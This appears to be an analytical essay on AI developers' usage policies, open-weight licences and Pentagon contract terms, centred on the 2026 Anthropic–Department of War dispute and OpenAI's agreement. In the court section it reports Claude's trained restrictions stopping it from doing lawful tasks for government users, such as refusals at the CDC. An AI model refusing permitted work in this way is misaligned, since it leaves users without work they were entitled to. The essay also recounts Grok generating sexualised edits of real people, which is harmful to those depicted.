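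Meta left the ban in its published policy, including the version for Llama 3.3, released that December. Making an exception has an advantage over what OpenAI did because it keeps the rule in place for everyone else, but someone who reads only the policy will wrongly conclude that the ban applies to Lockheed Martin. Klyman had noted before the announcement that a developer might negotiate such private terms with a weapons maker.

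### Anthropic: tighter and looser in the same month

Two changes to Anthropic's policies took effect within ten days of each other in September 2025. The first restricted who could use Claude. Anthropic already refused service in certain countries, including China, but companies based there could still get access through subsidiaries elsewhere. On 5 September it barred any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries, wherever the subsidiary operated. It cited the risk that such owners could be forced to share data or help with military and intelligence work.

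This change tightened the policy. A Singapore firm with a Chinese parent could no longer use Claude, although neither the firm nor its work had changed. The rule is easier to apply than the US government's June 2026 order on foreign nationals, because a company's ownership usually appears in records while a user's nationality does not. However, it does not address companies that hide their owners.

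The second change was a general revision of the usage policy, announced on 15 August and in force from 15 September. According to Tech Edition's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns*, the old policy had banned all campaign and lobbying content, while the new one banned uses that deceive voters, disrupt democratic processes or target voters and campaigns. Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reported complaints from users that the old rule got in the way of legitimate research and writing.

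The old rule prohibited using Claude to write an honest leaflet for a council candidate, but the new one did not. Both prohibited using it to pick out voters for tailored messages. The current policy's section on democratic processes covers deception, disruption and voter suppression but does not mention targeting. Some targeting may still fall under a separate ban on tracking people without their consent.

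The same revision added a section on hacking, which Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* linked to misuse the company had described in a threat report that March. Much of the section made existing bans explicit, since the policy already banned illegal uses and unauthorised hacking is generally illegal. Anthropic also published examples of forbidden uses for AI agents as a supplement to the policy.

Anthropic has narrowed and then widened the scope of its duties for sensitive uses. *Updating our Usage Policy* introduced them for businesses whose products affected decisions in areas such as healthcare. The 2025 revision limited them to products that consumers use directly. The current text applies them to anyone who uses Claude for a high-risk recommendation about a person, including a lender deciding whether to refuse a loan, even if the applicant never sees Claude's answer.

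### OpenAI and xAI: rules that existed before the trouble

On 30 September 2025, OpenAI launched its video generator Sora 2 with an app for sharing the videos. It had told studios and agencies that their characters could appear in users' videos unless the companies opted out. The app quickly filled with well-known cartoon and game characters. On 3 October, Sam Altman wrote that rights holders would get more detailed control over their characters, similar to the opt-in arrangement that already applied to real people's likenesses. He warned that some videos would still get through.

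OpenAI's terms had never permitted users to infringe copyright, so the rule for users hardly changed, but the product's default did. At launch, the product allowed a studio's characters unless the studio opted out, whereas under the new approach it would exclude them until the studio opted in. OpenAI could reverse the default quickly because it hosted the model. The three-day interval also suggests that OpenAI could have foreseen the problem, since studios did not need to see three days of videos to know that they would object.

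xAI's case did far more harm. In late December 2025 its chatbot Grok began letting people on the social network X edit pictures that others had posted. Users had it undress women, and in some cases children, and the results appeared in public replies. xAI's policy already forbade pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. The company first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, on 9 January. Regulators in several countries opened inquiries, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. On 14 January X said it had put technical measures in place to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, for paying users too.

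The new limit went slightly beyond the old ban, since a picture of someone in a bikini is not necessarily pornographic, but mostly xAI began to enforce a rule it had already written. Without a matching safeguard, the usage policy had allowed the company to blame users for images that its own software made in public. The announcement covered only the Grok account on X and did not settle what people could do in the separate Grok app.

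### Should developers be free to revise their rules?

Developers have good reasons to keep their policies open to revision. They can't foresee every use, and a rule written for a chatbot may make little sense for an agent that operates other software or a machine. They also learn from misuse. In its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that AI makes attackers more dangerous mainly by letting them work faster and more broadly at every stage of an attack, rather than by giving them new exploits. A policy that banned only writing exploits would not cover most of that work.

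Some bans are mistakes from the start. Klyman points out that Meta forbade the use of Llama 2 in operating heavy machinery where this could cause injury or death, without defining "heavy machinery". A robotics company using the model to turn spoken instructions into robot commands might have broken the rule. Bans on content about illegal drugs can also stop social services from writing advice that keeps addicts alive. If developers could never loosen a rule, such errors would be permanent, and a cautious developer might write fewer rules.

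Policy changes can harm the people who rely on the existing rules. A company may spend a year building a product around a permitted use, and a revision it had no say in may then prohibit that use. Large customers can negotiate their own terms, but individuals can't. A notice period gives users time to adapt, if the danger that prompted the change isn't too urgent to allow one. But notice doesn't help someone who chose a developer because it promised never to do something, if the developer later drops that promise.

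The more serious objection is that companies tend to relax limits that become expensive. OpenAI's old ban would have ruled out lucrative Pentagon work, and the company removed it as the military's interest grew. Krishan (2026) reports in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, found in its summer 2026 safety index that the industry was reversing its military bans.

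Developers can reply that loosening a rule may be both profitable and right. Applying the old wording of OpenAI's policy to DARPA's work on software bugs protected nobody, and Anthropic's narrower political rule mainly helped people who wanted to write honestly about politics. Outside pressure can also make rules stricter. Sora 2 changed in three days because powerful rights holders objected, and Grok changed after governments intervened.

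But those examples also show that the process serves people who can put pressure on developers. Film studios have lawyers, and X's users live in countries with regulators. People who might be hurt by a foreign army's use of a model are not customers and may never learn that the model was involved, so they depend on the developer keeping a rule that costs it money. It seems reasonable to let developers revise most of their rules freely, but to put the few that protect such outsiders into laws or contracts that the developer can't change alone. The contracts that AI companies have negotiated with the Pentagon are a test of how well contracts can do this.

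### Why new terms don't reach old copies

A developer of a hosted model can require users to accept a new policy to keep using the model. With open weights, permission to use the model comes from the licence attached to the downloaded copy. The developer can set different terms for its next model, or for later downloads of the same one, but it generally can't impose them on people who already have a licence.

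In July 2024, Meta began to let people use Llama 3.1's outputs to train other models, which its earlier licence had forbidden. The ban still applied to Llama 2's outputs. Old terms can also spread long after a developer has adopted new ones, because people build new models from existing ones. Klyman cites a count of more than 3,000 models on the hosting site Hugging Face that used the Llama 2 licence.

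Some developers try to avoid this problem by having the licence refer to a policy on their website. Llama's licence does this, and Meta might argue that users have to follow the current version. But a court might not accept that a company can rewrite a licence by editing a web page, and a user who downloaded the model years ago has no particular reason to check the page.

After releasing a model's weights openly, a developer can easily loosen the usage rules but can hardly ever tighten them. It can give existing users more freedom without their consent by promising not to enforce a ban. Meta's exception for defence users could therefore cover copies that contractors already had, whereas a new ban on surveillance, for example, would not have applied to those copies.

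Even the original rules are difficult to enforce. Lawyers disagree over whether copyright protects model weights, and if it doesn't, a copyright licence may have little force. The developer also can't see what people do with a model on their own computers. Companies still tend to comply because they want to avoid legal trouble, but the restrictions have much less effect on individuals who mean harm.

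Many open models carry no such restrictions. Mistral released Mixtral and xAI released Grok-1 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not limit what people use the software for. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists the ten conditions of the standard definition of open source. One forbids discrimination against any field of activity, so a licence that bans military use does not meet the definition. Mozilla also estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months on the length of task they can complete. A use that a developer bans on its hosted model may therefore soon be possible on an open model whose licence permits it.

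## Use restrictions written into government contracts

A developer can change its usage policy on its own, but changing a negotiated contract normally requires both parties to agree. A contract can also permit uses that the published policy forbids. In January 2026, for example, the terms covering the Pentagon's use of Claude allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system selects and attacks targets without a human decision. Those two prohibitions led to a dispute that reached two federal courts.

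### Three ways to write a limit

A contract's prohibition on a specific use applies even if the law allows that use. Its scope depends on how the contract defines its terms. For example, an agency and its supplier may disagree about how many people the agency has to watch before its surveillance is "mass", or whether a weapon is "autonomous" if a commander approves the area but not the individual target.

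A clause permitting "all lawful purposes" adds no limits beyond the law, and the customer's own lawyers usually decide what the law allows unless a court disagrees. This is convenient for a large organisation because its staff don't have to learn new rules.

The third way is to permit lawful uses but list particular laws and policies the customer must follow. If those rules bind the customer anyway, listing them mainly gives the supplier a right to end the contract over a breach. The list does more if it keeps the customer bound by a rule that the government later relaxes, or turns an internal policy into a promise to the supplier.

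### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. In July it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to 200 million dollars over two years. The two prohibitions applied throughout, and the department did not treat them as a security risk. One of its agencies had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

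In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the department's secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

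Anthropic's chief executive gave a different reason for each refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). Amodei wrote that today's models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without people, though such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He had offered to work with the department on making the models more reliable. He objected to surveillance because the law allows too much of it. Agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine those records into a picture of anyone's life.

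The department replied that it did not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, which its spokesman, Sean Parnell, called illegal, or to have autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. The dispute was therefore less about any planned use than about who would decide what the words meant. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) quoted an Anthropic spokesperson complaining that the department's last compromise came with "legalese" that would let the department disregard the safeguards at will.

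On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated Claude as essential to it.

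Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and some others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation. He also barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence.

Talks nevertheless continued. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department, emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing that "we are very close here".

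### Two laws and two courts

The department relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The first lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert them. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She read the first law as aimed at covert acts such as hacking, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She also found that the department had skipped required steps, including seriously considering milder measures.

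Lin's most serious finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements. In a memorandum that supported this finding, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic had engaged in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with the company.

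The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. In April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to suspend the designation under this law while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court gave more weight to the military's needs during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses.

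On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation overseas. The majority accepted that this left the department unsure whether the model would work when needed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and had seen no evidence of malice by the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

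The different wording of the two laws explains only part of the disagreement. On free speech, the courts drew opposite conclusions from largely the same events. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements, while the appeals majority concluded that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

Lin's order also makes the incidents look less alarming. An Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned Claude's use in the overseas operation when speaking to a software vendor. The government identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop that use, and before the designation, Amodei told the department that he had no objection to it. The refusals that government lawyers repeatedly cited occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

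The evidence that the department feared sabotage is weak. Its negotiator was close to a deal with Anthropic, and in April the NSA, which is part of the department, began using Mythos Preview, according to news reports that Lin cited. The appeals majority's worry that a model might refuse a lawful task is more reasonable, but the usual remedy would be to buy a different model. The department argued that this would not keep Claude out of its subcontractors' work, but Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already appear to address subcontractors.

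Together, the rulings let the department keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but contractors can still use Claude in unrelated business. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). CCIA, a trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, also warns that the ruling leaves other contractors uncertain about what might count as a risk (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

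Outside lawyers have also questioned the decision. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reasoning, although Congress had described the threats it had in mind. By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected a rehearing because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and a rehearing would not guarantee that Anthropic wins.

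### OpenAI's agreement

On 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, covering classified systems. OpenAI published the main terms the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

The agreement combines the second and third ways of writing a limit. The department may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. When it handles private information for intelligence work, it must follow the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and several surveillance laws and directives. It may not use the models for "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information". In American law, "U.S. persons" include citizens and permanent residents.

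The models also may not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This is narrower than OpenAI's stated red line, which rules out any use of its technology to direct such weapons. If no law or policy requires human control of a particular weapon, the published clause does not prohibit a model from directing it, and OpenAI would have to rely on its technical safeguards.

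On 2 March OpenAI announced two more provisions. The first says that, consistent with applicable laws, the system must not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of U.S. persons or nationals. The second clarifies that this prohibits deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including by buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The provisions addressed the main gap in the law that Amodei had described four days earlier.

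OpenAI also reported that the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. Neither quoted provision mentions those agencies, so it is unclear whether the affirmation is a binding term. It is also unclear whether the department has signed the amendment. OpenAI wrote that the two sides had "worked together to add additional language to our agreement", which suggests that they had settled the text, but it did not mention a signature or an effective date.

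### One purchase of location data

A hypothetical case shows how these wordings differ in practice. A Pentagon security office that is not an intelligence agency lawfully buys a year of phone location records for an American city with a naval base. It asks a model to find the phones that repeatedly passed the base, then work out where their owners live and whom they meet. The office is looking for foreign spies, but nearly all the phones belong to Americans.

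| Wording | Does it allow the analysis? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans | Probably not | A definition of "mass" that excludes a single city |
| "All lawful purposes" | Yes | A law against buying or analysing the data |
| OpenAI's terms of 27 February | Probably | A finding that the monitoring is "unconstrained" |
| OpenAI's added terms of 2 March | Unclear | The meaning of "intentionally" |

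Anthropic's prohibition on mass surveillance protects a city's population better than it protects an individual. If a government office used its records to follow one journalist, this would hardly count as mass surveillance. OpenAI's added terms omit the word "mass", so they would prohibit deliberately tracking that journalist. In this respect they are stricter than the prohibition Anthropic lost its contracts over.

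OpenAI's original terms add little in this case. If the listed laws let the office buy and study the records without a warrant, it can comply with all of them and still map the movements of the city's residents. It could also write down a purpose and have a supervisor approve each search, then argue that its monitoring was not "unconstrained".

The added terms include the word "intentionally", so they depend on what the office intends. This wording makes sense because an agency studying foreign data can't always avoid records about Americans, and a supplier should not be able to cancel a defence contract over one stray record.

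But the security office could use the same word to argue that it intends only to catch spies and that the Americans' records are incidental. It would have some precedent, because American surveillance law distinguishes between an agency's targets and the people whose data it collects along the way. The opposite reading is closer to ordinary English, since someone who opens every letter in a city to find one from a spy has opened all the others on purpose. The published provisions don't settle the question.

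The parties could reduce the doubt by prohibiting any search that the agency knows will mostly cover Americans, while allowing it to delete stray records without penalty. They should also define "identifiable". A data broker might sell records as anonymous because they omit names, but records that show a phone at the same house every night can usually be used to identify its owner.

### When the law changes

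Under an "all lawful purposes" clause, the permitted uses change with the law. If Congress prohibited agencies from buying location data, the security office would have to stop buying it. If the government relaxed a rule, the office could do more without asking the supplier. A prohibition named in the contract would stay the same in either case.

OpenAI maintains that its agreement refers to the weapons and surveillance rules "as they exist today", so later changes to those rules can't loosen the limits. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026), by two founders of a legal technology company, examines that claim. The published terms only partly support it. The terms cite the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, with its date, 25 January 2023, which is good evidence that the parties meant that version. However, the sentence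 that cites it concerns testing before deployment. The separate ban on independently directing weapons refers only to "law, regulation, or Department policy", with no date.

The surveillance terms have a similar weakness, because the laws and directives they cite can change. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" are when Congress passed those laws, and it has amended both since. "Applicable" directives would normally mean those in force when the department uses the model.

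The department writes its own policy, so if Hegseth dropped a requirement for human control over some weapon, he could arguably narrow the ban without OpenAI's consent. The contract would then lose its main advantage over a usage policy. A sentence stating that every listed rule applies as it stood on 27 February 2026 would remove the doubt. OpenAI published only what it called the relevant language, so the full contract may already contain such a sentence.

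### Who would notice a breach

Anthropic could not have detected a breach of its terms itself and would have had to rely on the department, a journalist or a whistleblower to report one. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the limits on the department as purely contractual. Anthropic can't see the department's prompts, and it can't alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. A monitor in Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but it can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores.

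These facts also weaken the accusation that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations, though the department had some basis for its concern. Michael stated that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the prohibitions. Anthropic may have meant to be flexible, but a commander under attack can't wait for a company's approval. It would be better to agree on emergency exceptions in advance or have none.

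OpenAI relies much more on technical limits. Its models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI operates the safeguards and can update the classifiers. Engineers with security clearances work alongside the department. OpenAI says this lets it "independently verify" that the department respects its red lines. It considers this better protection than Anthropic's approach of relying mainly on usage terms.

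OpenAI would see more than Anthropic could. In the hypothetical case, a classifier might detect that the coordinates are in an American city, but it would be less likely to detect where the office got the records or how it will use the answers. An engineer with clearance could ask about both but could not publish classified details, so outsiders would depend on OpenAI to act on what its staff learned.

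OpenAI could respond to a breach by ending the contract, but it would lose the business and might face treatment like Anthropic's. The company therefore has a strong reason to accept the department's interpretation of the contract in a doubtful case. A right to suspend only the disputed use, while the rest of the service continued, would be easier to exercise.

The cloud requirement is also only a partial barrier to autonomous weapons. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model running on the device, known as edge deployment. That is true of a drone that has to keep fighting after it loses its radio link. But a model in a data centre could choose a target and send instructions to a weapon that stays connected. Protection would then depend on OpenAI's safeguards and staff detecting what the model was doing.

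Technical limits also create a legal risk for the supplier. The D.C. Circuit treated the restrictions Anthropic trained into Claude as evidence that the model might not perform as needed. OpenAI runs its system's safeguards and can change them, so it has more continuing control over that system than Anthropic had over a deployed copy of Claude. Under the court's reasoning, a future secretary who distrusted OpenAI could cite that control as a reason to exclude it. A supplier's ability to enforce its terms might therefore make it easier to classify as a risk.

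The department accepted OpenAI's control over its own safeguards on the same day it moved to exclude Anthropic. It could explain this by pointing out that only OpenAI had agreed to lawful use, but that explanation concerns contract terms and trust in the supplier rather than any particular danger in Claude.

### Who should set the limits

Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress, but not the head of an AI company. Soldiers also need equipment that works for every lawful order, and they can't stop during an operation to ask how a supplier interprets a clause. If a dozen suppliers each added their own moral terms, the military would have to follow a patchwork of rules no legislature had approved. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues on similar grounds that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control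 over lawful military uses. Thayer had filed a brief for the government in the appeals case.

This argument is convincing against letting a company approve operations one at a time, but less so against a prohibition that both sides accept in advance. Officials of an elected government agreed to Anthropic's terms, and they could have bought from someone else.

A supplier also has good reasons to refuse a use it considers unsafe. It has tested the model more than anyone else and knows more about how the model fails. If an unreliable model picks the wrong target, soldiers or civilians will be harmed, and the supplier will share the responsibility. Amodei and Lin both accepted that the department was free to choose its supplier, and Amodei offered to help it move to another one.

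A refusal does the government little harm when it has alternatives, and OpenAI's agreement shows that it had one. The harm would be much greater if one company's model were far ahead of the rest, or if every leading developer refused the same lawful use. In the second case, the companies would together be making defence policy, even if unintentionally. An objection based on reliability should end once good tests show that the models are reliable enough. Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance is different, because a more capable model would make the surveillance more effective.

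The argument that the law lags behind AI is strongest for surveillance. In the past, an agency could buy millions of location records but did not have enough analysts to study most of them. That shortage protected people even where the law did not. AI removes much of the need for analysts without any change in the law, so a clause allowing all lawful purposes permits more surveillance than legislators are likely to have had in mind.

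The government can reply that Congress knows agencies buy this data. As Amodei acknowledged, the practice remains legal despite opposition from both parties. A company has no special authority to enforce a ban that Congress has not passed. Amodei partly agrees, since he argued in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026) that Congress should set the limits.

A law would protect people better than any of these contracts, because an agency that one supplier turns down can take the same records to another. Until Congress passes one, a named prohibition with defined terms is the most dependable wording of the three, provided somebody can check whether the agency complies. An inspector general with the right clearances could check this without giving any company a say in military operations.

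## Announcing a change: speed, notice and explanation

OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement, defended it and rewrote it in less than three days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed the rush, but a developer that changes the rules for a model can rush the announcement, the notice or the explanation. In the announcement, the developer tells people that something has changed or will change. Notice is the time between the announcement and the change taking effect. In the explanation, the developer says what is different and why.

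A developer can announce a change quickly, give notice before it takes effect, or explain it, without doing the other two. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced and explained the suspension the same day but gave customers no notice. OpenAI announced its January 2024 policy rewrite in a public changelog but did not mention there that it had removed the ban on military use. In October 2026, OpenAI's *We're updating our Usage Policies* (2026) gave a month's notice that services offering other people direct access to its models would need approval, but it did not give a reason.

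### From Friday night to Monday night

Altman announced the agreement in a post on X late on Friday 27 February, hours after the Trump administration moved against Anthropic. Bloomberg Law published *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026) at 10:12 pm Eastern Time. Altman wrote that the department agreed with OpenAI's principles on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force, and that "we put them into our agreement".

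On Saturday OpenAI published the main terms and its reasons, and Altman invited questions on X. On Monday Altman approached Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, to rework the contract, people familiar with the matter told Axios. That evening Altman posted a memo to staff in which he wrote, "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday". By 9:39 pm, about 71 hours after the first report of the deal, the legal news service MLex had summarised the post in *OpenAI amends US defense contract that CEO deems 'rushed' in retrospect* (2026). Axios's sources said nobody had formally signed the new language yet, so OpenAI announced the correction early too.

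Altman had explained the haste on Saturday, in answers that Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic* quotes at length. He said OpenAI had long planned to do only unclassified work, but that week it found the department flexible about what the company needed. He wanted to calm the conflict between the government and the AI industry, and had negotiated for other labs to get similar terms. He also worried that OpenAI could itself be labeled a supply-chain risk in a later dispute over what was legal, and hoped that acting fast would make this less likely.

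Money is a less convincing explanation. An OpenAI official valued the contract at a few million dollars, compared with company revenue of more than 20 billion dollars. The immediate income was not worth a scandal, though the contract could have led to larger ones.

*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) reports that behind the hurry was a larger fear that the government might nationalise an AI lab or force one to supply its technology. Altman said that if the deal calmed things down, OpenAI would "look like geniuses", and if not, people would keep calling the company rushed and careless. The department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on Tuesday. Within four days, then, the deal had failed its main test, calming things down, though the department and Anthropic were still negotiating and nobody can know how those talks would have gone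 without the deal.

Even if OpenAI had good reason to reach an agreement that night, it had less reason to describe it publicly before it was ready to show the terms. The department, which OpenAI wanted to calm, already knew about the deal. The news would probably have leaked, and a secret deal made on the night of Anthropic's exclusion would probably have looked worse than an announced one. But a short statement that the two sides had agreed in principle and would publish the terms before signing would also have dealt with a leak.

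### What the backlash figures measure

The best-known figure from that weekend is a 295% rise in US removals of the ChatGPT phone app from Friday to Saturday. Kara Lee (2026) reported it in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, using estimates from the app analytics company Sensor Tower. The figure measures the change from one day to the next, not the share of users who removed the app. If 10,000 people had removed the app on Friday, 39,500 would have removed it on Saturday. Lee does not give the number of removals, so the figure can't show how many customers OpenAI lost. The rise was unusual, since the average daily change over the previous 30 days was 9%. From Saturday to Tuesday, average daily removals were about three times the level of the month before.

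One-star ratings in Apple's App Store rose even faster. They increased by 775% on Saturday and doubled on Sunday, and there were more than 5,000 on Monday.

Actual use changed less. ChatGPT's daily US app users fell 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but some of that may have been a normal weekend dip, because the number was only 2% lower than the week before. Website visits fell more, and on Sunday they were 17% lower than a week earlier. Anthropic's Claude rose to first place in the US App Store on Saturday, from 124th a month earlier, and on Monday it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times larger than Claude's. Lee also mentions that Anthropic had recently released a feature for importing a user's memory from other chatbots, which may account for some of the switching.

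These numbers show that many people disliked the deal, but not which part. OpenAI published the terms on the same day that removals jumped, so many of those who left had probably reacted to the news alone, and better wording might not have kept them. The rewritten terms did not quickly reduce removals, which rose another 8% on Tuesday, although one day is too short to judge.

### Poor communication or a poor contract

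In his memo, Altman mostly treats the mistake as one of timing and presentation. He writes that the issues were complex and demanded "clear communication", and that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". If that were the whole problem, a better explanation of the same contract would have answered the critics.

A perfect explanation on Friday night would not have answered the complaint about purchased data, because the original wording had a gap that people would simply have found sooner. On Saturday people asked what would happen if a military agency used OpenAI's models to analyse phone location records bought from a broker. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, replied, "We can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets", and added that the contract did prohibit mass domestic surveillance. An AI supplier can't stop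 an agency from buying records, but it can forbid the agency to analyse them with its model, and two days later OpenAI's new text did so. Axios pointed out that the earlier wording mentioned only "private information", which would have left purchased location, browsing and financial data available.

OpenAI and the department described the change as a clarification. One new provision begins "for the avoidance of doubt", which lawyers use to spell out what a contract already means. A Pentagon official told Axios that the addition showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". The two sides may well have understood the deal this way from the start, but their shared understanding in March would not help much if a later official read the contract differently, so putting it in writing changed the protection. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*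 (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, who called the new text "a significant improvement over the previous language" on surveillance.

The rewrite left other complaints unresolved. Bullock noted that it did not address autonomous weapons. The political researcher Tyson Brody, quoted by TechSpot (2026), objected to the loophole in the word "intentionally". Government rules also prevented OpenAI from publishing the full contract because it covered a classified system, and Bullock thought it impossible to judge the protections without the rest. Some of the company's staff and outside analysts sensibly proposed letting independent lawyers read the whole contract and share their analysis with worried employees.

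Others objected to making the deal at all while the government was punishing a competitor. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School told Nolan that AI companies could have "stood together against the Pentagon" but let the administration play them off against one another. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI researcher, wrote publicly that he did not think "this deal was worth it". A slower announcement might have looked less opportunistic to these critics, but they would still have objected to the decision.

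The clearest fault that OpenAI could fix was in the contract, and it did fix it. Haste contributed because it left critics no time to read a draft. Once they had the text, they found the gap in less than a day. Many of OpenAI's own employees were critics too, and had signed a letter that week supporting Anthropic's position. The company could have shown a few of them the surveillance clause before signing.

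Altman compared the revision to iterative deployment, writing that OpenAI would "continue to learn and refine as we go". The comparison is limited because OpenAI can roll back a model on its own but needs the other party's consent to change a contract. It may have got that consent quickly because the department had just ordered Claude out of its systems and wanted a replacement. A supplier that customers need less might be unable to change the terms it first agreed to.

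### A rewording that people took for a ban

Four months earlier, OpenAI had the opposite problem. Many people believed that it had changed a great deal, when it had changed little and explained almost nothing.

On 29 October 2025, OpenAI merged several policy documents into one. In the changelog of its *Usage policies* (2026), OpenAI describes the result as "a universal set of policies across OpenAI products and services". The merged policy prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a qualified professional was suitably involved.

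The betting platform Kalshi posted that "ChatGPT will no longer provide health or legal advice" and later deleted the post. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health, replied that the claim was not true and that the rule was not new, as The Verge reported in *No, ChatGPT hasn’t added a ban on giving legal and health advice*. PPC Land, a marketing news site, described archived screenshots from March 2025 that already contained the rule. ChatGPT answered medical questions and drafted contracts as before.

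By then the story had spread. *ChatGPT no longer provides legal or medical advice*, published by an Uzbek news site, told readers that the chatbot would also stop giving guidance on education, housing, employment and insurance. OpenAI requires human review of automated decisions in these areas, and the site probably mistook that rule for a ban on discussing them. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) found that some lawyers had also celebrated a ban that did not exist, and concluded that the update was more a change in wording. The law firm Baker Donelson correctly told clients that the tools would work as before, but its *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* still called the updates "significant".

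Most of these readers confused a rule for users with a description of what the model would do. When a company lists things that people "cannot use our services for", it is natural to assume that the service will refuse to do them. The clause also left some doubt about whether it applied to a company selling an AI medical adviser or to a person asking about a rash.

OpenAI has since removed most of that doubt. The version in force since 20 November 2026 forbids "building or offering AI tools that provide others with tailored advice" of this kind without a professional's involvement. This plainly does not cover someone who asks about their own rash. The new wording is good evidence that the old clause needed explaining, even if its meaning had not changed.

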